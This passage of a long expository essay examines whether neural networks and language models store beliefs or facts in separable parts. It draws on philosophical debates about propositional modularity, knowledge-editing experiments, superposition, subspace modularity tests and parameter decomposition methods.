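The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed uses of the word "distributed" and showed that it covers more than one arrangement. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, one common meaning is just that many units carry each item. This is too weak for step 2, which also requires different items to share the same units or weights. Van Gelder preferred a stronger definition, in which storage is distributed when it is superposed, meaning that the same resources represent several different items. The items could be patterns of activity over one set of units or associations in one set of weights. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), describes the result as a single point in the space of representations that stands for many contents at once.

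This is broader than superposition in today's interpretability research, because it also covers features that share neurons but have directions at right angles.

Van Gelder also noted that superposition comes in degrees and depends on what one counts as a resource. The two facts in the two-weight unit, for example, share everything if the resources are single weights, but nothing if they are directions in the space of weights. Ramsey and colleagues found no separate parts among the units, weights and biases, but there could still be some under another division.

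Ordinary training also does not always spread everything evenly. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, who trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local the function of each of its 16 hidden units was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing more local units caused more severe and specific damage. Step 2 therefore has to be checked for each network and cannot be inferred from the fact that a learning algorithm set the weights.

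### Whether a cause needs a part of its own

Other critics accept that the facts are spread out but deny that this shows anything about causes. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that step 4 follows from step 3 only if a representation must be a discrete, identifiable structure to cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Egan compares representations to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in genetics. Nobody concludes that the gene does not cause the disease just because the complex of chemical structures that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

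Egan is right that a scattered state can be a cause. Clouseau's case is harder, because the two candidate causes may be scattered over the same weights, and one still needs a way to tell which one acted. Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument could ask whether the states that act separately in this network are the same ones that share its resources, since the example fails if they are not.

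The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test does not require separate parts. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when there is a second sufficient cause. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, he might still have drawn his conclusion without it, because he would have remembered that the hotel was closed.

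Ablation is a practical form of Clark's test and has the same weakness when a network has spare copies. Even removing every copy shows only that the network needed at least one of them to produce the answer, not which one produced it on a given occasion.

Stich also came to doubt the final step of the 1990 argument, though this doubt does not affect its claim about networks. Even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, concluding that the word "belief" refers to nothing requires a theory of reference, and Stich no longer thought there was a correct theory for such cases.

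### How much separateness beliefs need

The first premise has critics too. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that it faces a dilemma. If everyday psychology requires only that something in the head implement beliefs, as paper transactions implement an exchange of money, then the implementation need not itself be modular, and Network A is no threat. If everyday psychology requires a particular kind of inner machinery, Network A might be a threat, but there is no good evidence that it requires anything so specific.

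The philosopher Martin Davies defends a demanding version of the second option. According to Bogdan, Davies holds that the concept of a thinker requires a mind that builds its thoughts from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words. On this account, a network can depart from modularity within a single belief by having no separate part for "dogs" or for "fur". Network A has different input units for animals and attributes, but nothing makes its four hidden units keep the two separate. Bogdan agrees that an argument against beliefs would have to examine their internal structure, but he rejects Davies's premise, arguing that people ordinarily count anyone who solves problems and weighs means against ends as a thinker, regardless of how they do it.

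Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that beliefs were never completely discrete, because what a belief is and what it can cause depend on a large background of other beliefs and skills. A network whose stored contents are only partly separate could match beliefs of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues had already accepted part of this, granting that nobody could believe the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about cars, and that learning one fact often leads people to infer others. So the two sides differ mainly over how much has to stay the same when one belief changes, which researchers can measure in a network.

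### Changing one fact in a language model

Early methods for editing facts, such as ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), grew out of experiments that swapped or removed activations to find where a model retrieves a fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these experiments pointed to a few MLP layers in the middle of the model. These layers seem to work as an associative memory, in which the words for a subject produce a pattern called a key and the layer responds with a value that shapes the answer. ROME and MEMIT change the weights so that the same key produces a new value.

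The two-weight unit is a tiny memory of this sort, and it suggests when editing one answer should damage another. Suppose two keys have the same length and the angle between them is $\theta$. If we make the smallest change to the weights that shifts the first answer by $d$, the second answer shifts by $d\cos\theta$. The second answer therefore stays the same if the keys are at right angles, and shifts by almost as much as the first if they are nearly parallel.

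Baser and colleagues tested a measure close to this one in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Before editing, they computed the cosine of the angle between the model's internal states for two facts, each taken at the last word of the fact's subject. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for the other, using 1,000 pairs per model and five editing methods. The rank correlation between the cosine and the size of this side effect was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. For an older measure based on gradients, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.69.

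The correlations may somewhat overstate how predictable side effects are, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of them. A shift in the output also doesn't always turn a right answer into a wrong one. Still, the correlations are strong evidence that interference between facts follows a pattern. Facts are separable from some of their neighbours and entangled with others, and an experimenter can largely predict which. Entangled facts need not be related in meaning, so an edit about politics can disturb an answer about music.

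*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested whether editing one fact changes other facts about the same subject. Masked diffusion models write by filling in blanked-out words, while ordinary models write from left to right. The experiment made 100 single edits in each condition and scored only those that passed a check that the edit had worked, between 18 and 99 of them. On a test of whether other facts about the edited subject were unchanged, the diffusion models scored between 51 and 73 per cent and ordinary models between 41 and 65 per cent. Every condition scored 100 per cent on a different test, of whether adding a new answer to a question with several answers left the old ones in place. The results are a poor guide to which kind of model is easier to edit, because each condition's score covers a different set of successful edits, but they do show that even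 one small edit can change some facts and leave others intact.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, can do much more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that mention the same person, place or thing. They then trained four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on plausible falsehoods, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. For each falsehood, the training data included 150 question-and-answer pairs that asserted it and 500 on other subjects, meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. After training, they tested each model on facts up to five links away from the falsehood that it had previously got right.

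Across about 139,000 pairs, each consisting of one fact that was changed and another that was tested, roughly 36 per cent of the tested answers became wrong. Similar names explained little of this. The rate was about 64 per cent when the names were nearly identical, but such pairs made up less than 1 per cent of the total. For the least similar names, the rate was still 35 per cent. A tested answer was more likely to become wrong if many other facts had the same answer.

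Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not show that a language model lacks a separate, removable part for each fact. Their result would be very surprising if the model had such parts and fine-tuning found the right one. But a run could change a whole set of facts at once, and fine-tuning makes whatever weight changes lower the training error, even if other changes would be less disruptive. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the damage by making the model keep its original answers to a small set of popular questions during training, so at least some of the damage came from the editing method rather than from how the model stores facts.

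A good edit should also change some other answers. A person who came to believe that Lyon was the capital of France would change their mind about where the French parliament sits. Propositional modularity is compatible with that kind of spread, but it is harder to reconcile with spread that follows no line of reasoning, such as the jump from politics to music. The pattern of spread also depends on what one changes and how. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *RippleBench* that when researchers remove a whole topic such as virology from a model, other topics are damaged less the more distant they are in meaning from the removed one.

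These experiments fit a graded version of step 3, in which a fact can be changed separately from some facts but not others, much better than the absolute version, which none of them supports. They also concern only the first part of propositional modularity, that facts can be gained and lost one at a time. Testing whether a stored fact contributed to a particular answer calls for intervening on the model's activations while it is answering.

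### Knowledge without a feature of its own

Many interpretability researchers now look for separate representations in a network's activations, as the second version of the hidden-storage objection suggested. They have found many directions that stand for recognisable things, such as a language or a landmark. The strong feature hypothesis is the much stronger claim that everything a network represents takes the form of such directions, and that each has a meaning people can understand on its own. If this is true, a long enough list of these features would describe the whole computation, and the network would have separate, interpretable parts of the kind that step 3 denies.

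One good reason to doubt the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program may explicitly represent the board. But if it chooses one move over another because the move scored better in a search through thousands of continuations, it may have no internal state that represents the reason for its choice. Similarly, a network could treat knights correctly because of a collection of small circuits, without any direction that represents the rule for how knights move. Its knowledge of the rule would be a disposition of the whole collection.

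A list of features can also be too long, so finding more features does not always improve the division. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A method that looks for more than six features may report nine, one for each combination such as "red square", and so list parts that the network does not have. With no limit on the number of features, it could assign a separate one to every example in the data.

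Other features may be real but meaningless in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output and makes sense only as part of the procedure that uses it. If networks contain states like this, a researcher who interprets each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it will miss or mislabel them.

These arguments show only what networks could be like. A language model is unlikely to run a literal chess-style search within a single pass through its layers, and the directions that researchers have found are useful even if the list is incomplete. But the arguments do affect what one can infer from the list. A model can answer questions about many facts for which nobody has found a feature. Researchers may not have searched far enough, or some of those facts may exist only in how the weights respond to a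 question. In the second case, a longer list would never include them, and separating them would require dividing the weights instead.

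## Modules as directions in activation space

The two-weight unit stored two facts in the same two weights, but moving those weights in the right direction could change either fact without changing the other. Similarly, two functions can use every neuron in a layer and still be separable if each has its own pattern of activation across the neurons. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would miss these two modules and would have to ablate the right directions to find them.

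Saha and colleagues base three definitions of modularity on this possibility and test trained networks against them. Their modules are subspaces that pass the double-dissociation test. Small examples show what each definition allows and where all three fail.

### Two functions in the same two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to carry two signals, $a$ and $b$, for two different functions. The neurons have the activations

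$$n_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and later layers recover the signals as $a = (n_1+n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (n_1-n_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, different ablations have these effects:

| Ablated part | Recovered value of $a$ | Recovered value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The direction in which both neurons rise together | 0 | 1 |
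| The direction in which one rises as the other falls | 3 | 0 |

When two neurons carry two signals along the diagonals of their activation space, at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, ablating either neuron corrupts both signals. Ablating one of the diagonal directions removes one signal and leaves the other unchanged. The two functions therefore show a double dissociation when directions are ablated but not when neurons are, because the modules lie along the diagonals.

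The two directions don't have to be at right angles. Suppose $a$ lies along the first neuron's axis and $b$ lies 60 degrees away from it, so that $n_1 = a + b/2$ and $n_2 = (\sqrt{3}/2)\,b$. A later layer can still recover both signals exactly, as $b = 2n_2/\sqrt{3}$ and $a = n_1 - n_2/\sqrt{3}$. But the only direction an experimenter can delete without changing one signal is the direction of the other. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, so no rotation of the perpendicular axes would line up with both. The experimenter can instead compute $a$ and $b$, set one to zero, and rebuild the activations from the other.

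Separating modules gets harder as their directions get closer. The condition number measures this difficulty as the ratio between the most and the least that the change of coordinates stretches any direction. For two directions of equal length at an angle $\theta$, it is $\cot(\theta/2)$, which is 1 at 90 degrees, about 1.7 at 60 degrees and about 23 at 5 degrees. When it is large, the separation relies on small differences in activation, which noise can easily obscure.

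### Three features in two dimensions

The same two neurons can also represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers read each feature by measuring how far the activity extends along its direction. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. Like the scheme that stored two features in one number, this works only if the features seldom appear together.

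Deleting the direction of feature 1 removes feature 1 completely. It also removes the part of feature 2 that lay along that direction, so feature 2's readout falls from 1 to $1 - (1/2)^2 = 0.75$. The same happens to feature 3. Whether this drop matters depends on the later layers. A function that needed only a readout above 0.5 would be unaffected, and a behavioural test would then show a clean dissociation.

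No invertible linear map can separate all three features, because a two-dimensional space has only two coordinates. Assigning one coordinate to feature 1 and the other to feature 2 makes those two perfectly dissociable. But feature 3's direction is minus the sum of the other two, so it appears in both coordinates, and zeroing either coordinate halves its readout. This is another case where a pair of modules can be separated but the whole system cannot, here within a single layer.

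A test that Elhage and colleagues give for superposition marks the dividing line. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the feature directions, the features are in superposition when $W^\top W$ is not invertible. For the pair at right angles and the pair at 60 degrees, it is invertible. For the three features it is

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

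whose rows each add up to zero, so it has no inverse. A linear change of coordinates can give every feature its own coordinate only if the layer is not in superposition in this sense.

Features in superposition can still form larger modules, because groups of features can be separable even when the features within each group are not. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network that stores five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. Deleting that axis removes "heads" and "tails" without affecting the other three features, but changing "rock" disturbs "paper" and "scissors".

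To find such groups, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix $WW^\top$, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. In the example it stretches the plane by 1.5 and the axis by 2, so the two groups lie in separate eigenspaces (subspaces in which a matrix stretches every direction equally). Features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere with each other, but features that don't interfere can still share an eigenspace. For example, the matrix would stretch two triangles in separate planes by 1.5 each, so both would lie in one four-dimensional eigenspace.

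They also think that overlap within a group can have two different causes. A network might put "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" in the same dimensions only because the two topics rarely appear together. It might also put the days of the week in one subspace because their order matters to the task. Separating the days would lose information about how they relate, so the smallest separable part is not always the most informative.

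### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues start with a layer's activations $h$ and apply a linear map $Q$, then split the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first block is meant for function A and the second for function B. The third, called the residual, holds everything else and is unrelated to a transformer's residual stream. To ablate function A, the method sets $z_A$ to zero and converts back to ordinary activations with $Q^{-1}$.

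What counts as modular then depends on which maps one allows:

| Level of modularity | What $Q$ may do | Arrangement it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | Reorder the neurons (a permutation) | Each function has its own neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | Shared neurons, directions at right angles |
| Linear | Also stretch and shear, up to a limit on the condition number | Shared neurons, directions at other angles |

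The families are nested, since every reordering is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible. We can therefore learn something about how the network arranges its functions from the most restricted family that works. For example, if an invertible map works but no orthogonal map does, the functions have separate subspaces that are not orthogonal to each other.

In networks with well-defined tasks, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ together with two simple linear readouts, so that $z_A$ alone is enough to do task A and $z_B$ alone is enough to do task B. This objective doesn't reward them for keeping task B's information out of $z_A$. The ablation afterwards tests that. They summarise it in a double dissociation index,

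$$\text{DDI} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\bigr),$$

where $s_A$ is the accuracy that task A loses when they ablate its own block, and $c_A$ is what it loses when they ablate the other task's block. The index is thus the smaller intended loss minus the larger collateral loss. Because it stops at zero, a score of 0.00 could mean that the ablations did nothing or that they did a lot of damage to both tasks.

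### Recurrent networks

The clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps and feed their activations back into themselves. Each network had 256 neurons and learned eleven tasks used in psychology and neuroscience, with over 95 per cent accuracy on every task. Saha and colleagues chose two of these tasks, "Anti" and "DM1", because they share no computation. In "Anti", the network has to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

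They trained one kind of network with the softplus function, whose output is always positive, and another with tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. The scores for separating Anti from DM1 were:

| Network | Unit-level | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating the neurons most specialised for one task harmed the other task so much that the index was zero. A wider search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the axes revealed a substantial dissociation in the same network. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that pointed at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, and scores much above 0.8 are unlikely. The softplus network comes close to 0.8 but the tanh network does not, so the tanh network's two tasks are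 only partly separable even with the more flexible maps.

The linear score for softplus is slightly lower than the orthogonal one, although every orthogonal map is also an allowed linear map. So the scores reflect the maps the search found, which may not be the best available. The ablation results also partly guided the choice of map, because every 100 rounds of training, Saha and colleagues ran a rough version of the dissociation test and kept whichever map did best on it. They took the final scores from held-out trials, which limits this problem.

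Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had already found clusters in tanh networks that did not line up with single neurons, and offered an explanation for why the two kinds of network differ so much. Computations that might interfere with each other work best in perpendicular subspaces. Two activity patterns are perpendicular if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives zero. When no activation can be negative, the products can't cancel, so the total is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. (Softplus outputs never quite reach zero, so this holds approximately.) Tanh activations can be negative, so tanh networks can use patterns such as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular and involve both neurons.

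In a second experiment, ten tanh networks saw noisy evidence about motion and colour at once and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. Unit-level and orthogonal maps scored near zero, so a rotation was not enough. Linear maps scored about 0.28 when each task had 15 dimensions. This is a strong result, because the networks were right about 87 per cent of the time and guessing would get 50 per cent, so an ablation that merely reduced them to guessing could not score much above 0.37. Ablating the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent, while accuracy on colour fell only to 84 per cent.

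The same networks show that a direction can't be trusted just because it predicts something. Saha and colleagues also used regression to fit a single axis for motion and another for colour, and each explained over three quarters of the variance in its signal. Removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues tried to separate content (what a picture shows) from style (its texture, colours and artistic manner) in image models. They repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They then trained $Q$ on the results to place versions of the same scene close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style close together in the other.

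They then tested the subspaces on 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes and 100 styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style score is the proportion of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by the proportion in the content subspace. The content score is the reverse. A score of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a transformer for images, the scores were:

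| Allowed maps | Style score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image models showed the same progression. ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, were the main exception, with both scores below 1.3 even for invertible maps. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets may encode style in a form that linear maps can't easily separate.

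Results were similar for grammar and meaning in language models. The researchers measured how much better the "right" subspace was than the "wrong" one at retrieving a matching sentence, as a fraction of the right subspace's accuracy. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), reordering neurons gave an advantage of zero for both, while invertible maps gave 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning. The result for meaning is less surprising than it sounds, because paraphrases often share words with the original, whereas the sentences with matching grammar shared very few.

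These retrieval tests show what information each subspace holds, but not whether the model uses the subspace for the corresponding function. The paper's abstract says that content and style, and grammar and meaning, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the main text reports ablations only for the recurrent networks. The motion and colour axes are a good reason to care about the difference, since they too held the right information. Saha and colleagues say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and test whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures. Until someone does that, the evidence for modules in these image and language models is considerably weaker than in the recurrent networks.

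### Whether the map creates the separation

An invertible linear map adds no information, so it cannot create a separation between modules that wasn't already there. Anything separable after the map was already separable before it, by deleting a suitable subspace not aligned with the coordinate axes. The next layer of a network usually begins with a linear step, so it could read either block directly. Still, a search over a huge number of maps might find one that happens to pass the test, and Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this.

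For each motion-and-colour network, they first made 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned map but in different directions. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average in this experiment, and the random ones scored 0.0009. When they shuffled the correct answers and trained new maps, the average was 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base also brought the scores back to about 1.

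The shuffled controls rule out only a crude kind of overfitting, because a shuffled label has no systematic connection to the activations. A better control uses two real functions that should be inseparable. In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate DM1 from a version with a delay between the stimuli, and from a version in which the network must ignore some of the input. Both versions rely on the same comparison as DM1. The maps had plenty of freedom and enough information about both tasks in each pair, but they failed to separate them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

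Another experiment attempted to separate the exact content of an image from its category, using stylised pictures of handwritten digits. The "category" subspace was worse than the "content" subspace at finding pictures of the same digit. This is reassuring but was bound to happen, since anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit.

The subspaces can also be checked against brain scans. The style subspaces of image models better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspaces better predicted activity in areas associated with recognising objects, which fits what neuroscientists already believed about those areas. Meaning predicted activity in the language areas better than grammar did overall, so those two did not divide up the brain in the same way.

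Together, the controls make it very unlikely that the maps created the separation found in the recurrent networks. There is more doubt about the image models because some of their maps had condition numbers around 10,000 and so relied on extremely small differences in some directions. The controls also apply only to linear maps. The risk that a map creates the structure it seems to reveal is much more serious when researchers allow arbitrary nonlinear maps between a network and a proposed explanation.

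### More than two subspaces

Saha and colleagues separate only two functions at a time, so features 1 and 2 of the 120-degree example would pass their test even though ablating either one also damages feature 3.

The two tasks also depend on the residual block, which lies outside their private subspaces. When Saha and colleagues ablated it in the motion-and-colour networks, accuracy fell to about 72 per cent on both tasks. The block could contain a computation that both tasks need or redundant information about each. In either case, the network is more like two modules that share some of their parts than two self-contained ones.

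In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) try to divide a whole layer at once, without naming the functions in advance. They start from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word. A network can let such features overlap because they never appear together, but it should keep them separate from features that vary independently, such as the topic of the text. If so, each group of mutually exclusive features would be in superposition within its own subspace, and these subspaces would be orthogonal to each other.

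Huang and Hahn trained a small network on 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time, and the network put the groups in perpendicular subspaces. To find such subspaces in a real model, they rotate the activations, split the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjust the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within every block. A bad division mixes independent groups in one block, which produces many more combinations of features and spreads the points out. If two blocks still carry much information about each other, the method merges them.

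The tests in GPT-2 Small used circuits that other researchers had already worked out to check whether patching one piece of information, such as the previous word, had its effect through one subspace or many. Scores ranged from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one subspace), and anything over 0.6 counted as satisfactory. The method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random directions.

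Huang and Hahn also tested a larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave it a text stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete a sentence about which prize Planck won. The model could copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics", and on prompts of this kind it copied about 60 per cent of the time. They found a double dissociation between recall and copying, using patching instead of deletion. Patching one subspace of 256 dimensions, out of 1,536, could stop the model from recalling the true answer but did not interfere with copying. Another subspace, of 64 dimensions, mattered for copying but not for recall.

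The division is far from complete. Huang and Hahn could not find a clear meaning for some of the small subspaces, and the meaning of others changed with the context. They also start with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, which is too coarse for a variable with only a few values. Finally, they require all the subspaces to be perpendicular, which restricts their method to rotations. The motion-and-colour networks had separable functions that no rotation could find, and the method would miss similar functions in a language model.

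### Shared neurons or other coordinates

In the first worked example, each neuron carries both signals, but each diagonal direction carries only one. Whether the link between components and representations is exclusive therefore depends on whether the components are neurons or directions. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, call modularity "explicit" when the modules are separate groups of neurons and "implicit" when they are subspaces. They describe the implicit kind as a rotated version of the explicit kind. On that view, Saha and colleagues have found ordinary exclusive modules in a rotated coordinate system.

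Treating modules as directions seems right for the residual stream of a transformer. The stream has no natural axes, so if two functions share all its coordinates, that only reflects the axes we chose, and we could remove the sharing by choosing better ones.

It is less convincing where an activation function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the two neurons of the first example pass their values through tanh before a later layer receives them. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the later layer recovers a value of 0.86 for $a$. If $b$ is also 1, the recovered value of $a$ drops to 0.63. If $a$ and $b$ had a neuron each, $b$ would not affect the recovered value of $a$. No rotation can undo this effect of sharing neurons. Changing one neuron's activation function would also affect both signals, so one may be able to ablate two functions separately without being able to modify them separately.

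The arrangement a network learns seems to depend heavily on its data. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on tasks whose rule changed with the context, like choosing fruit for a snack now or for tomorrow. Neurons specialised by context mainly when the inputs had few dimensions. With high-dimensional inputs, the networks used separate subspaces or no modules at all, depending on how many tasks they learned. According to *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, whether single neurons specialise depends on whether the underlying variables take a wide enough spread of combined values. The variables need not be statistically independent. Johnston and Fusi (2026) later reported in *When and why modular representations emerge* that modular representations help a network learn related tasks quickly, while non-modular ones help with unrelated tasks.

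Choosing better coordinates also cannot separate functions that use the same subspace. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. While receiving the cue that identified the task, the networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular one only for the fifth, which needed working memory. Brains may also reuse subspaces across functions. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, found that mice reused one subspace of neural activity for new stimuli and another for different kinds of memory.

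This is much closer to what Anderson meant by reuse, since one subspace can perform a single operation, such as holding a direction in memory, that has many uses. Driscoll and colleagues found that their networks stored directions in a ring of stable states that several tasks shared. Disabling a cluster of neurons that helped turn the memory into a response impaired performance on tasks with a delayed response but not on the others. The researchers had suspected that the networks shared such structures because they had too few neurons, but networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, shared them too.

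## Modules as overlapping sets of weights

No choice of directions could separate the three features that shared two dimensions, but the matrix that writes them into the layer has a column for each. Deleting the first column stops the network from writing feature 1 and leaves features 2 and 3 unchanged. So functions that can't be separated in a layer's activations may still be separable in the weights.

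Parameter decomposition is a way of looking for such places. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and writes this list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. A weight of 5 might get 3 from one component and 2 from another, so it belongs partly to each. The two-weight unit that stored two facts already has this form, with one component for each fact:

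$$(w_1, w_2) = a\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12\right) + b\left(\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12\right).$$

### Splitting a matrix into overlapping pieces

Recent methods split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece $uv^\top$ is a column $u$ multiplied by a row $v^\top$. It measures how strongly the input matches the direction $v$ and adds that amount of $u$ to the output. Here is a small matrix split into two such pieces:

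$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both pieces contribute to all four weights. But the input $(1, 1)$ matches only the first piece, so the output is $(4, 2)$ with or without the second. The input $(1, -1)$ matches only the second, so the output is $(2, 6)$ with or without the first.

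We could also split the same matrix into its two columns, so that no weight belongs to both pieces. If the network only ever receives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the overlapping split is better, because each input needs only one of its pieces but would need both columns. If the network only ever receives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the columns are better. Which weights belong together therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the weights.

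A matrix can also split into more pieces than it has rows or columns. For example, the matrix for three features in two dimensions has only two rows but splits naturally into three pieces.

### The first method and its three aims

A network's weights can be split into a sum of components in countless ways, so a method needs criteria for choosing among them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three aims. The components should add up to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. The third aim rules out a trivial solution. Lee Sharkey, a co-author, pointed out in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that a single component consisting of the entire network would add up to the right weights.

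Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved might be spread across many neurons in several layers, yet one component could still hold the fact. Removing that component would change the output only on inputs that call for the fact. Ramsey and colleagues asked their critics to show that this kind of hidden but separate storage was likely.

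Attribution-based parameter decomposition used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for each input. It then kept only the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the network's output. The method recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy networks, but it was hard to extend beyond them. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need, and gradients often predict the effects of ablation poorly.

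### Random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made two changes. They replaced the network-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which researchers can group into larger components afterwards. They also replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. Small auxiliary networks predict each piece's causal importance for each input, a number $g$ between 0 and 1. During training the method multiplies the piece by

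$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. Training pushes the importances down but also tries to keep the output the same for any values of $r$. A piece can therefore get a low score only if the network does without it whichever other unneeded pieces are present.

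In a toy network with five features in two dimensions, the method had 20 pieces available and used five, one for each feature. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

In a harder example, a network with 50 neurons learned 100 simple functions, one for each input feature. Using one neuron per function, it could have learned only half of them, so it spread each function over many neurons. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. The matrix leading out of them behaved as a single block that every function depended on. Removing one input piece should therefore harm one function, while removing the output block would harm them all.

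Attribution-based decomposition had divided that output matrix into 100 pieces as well. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was an error caused by a poor guess at the number of components per input. They also say they had not known in advance which answer was right. So the correct division can be open to dispute even for a toy network that researchers train themselves.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried random ablations on GPT-2 Small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP layer, they found two pieces that the model used only for Bryant's name and one that it used only for Woods's. Suppressing an athlete's pieces made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence, which is a double dissociation between the two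 facts. A decomposition fitted to two sentences can't show how separate those facts are from everything else in the model, but a check on 100 synthetic facts suggested that the effect was not confined to one example.

### Worst-case ablations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious decomposition so far. It splits all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

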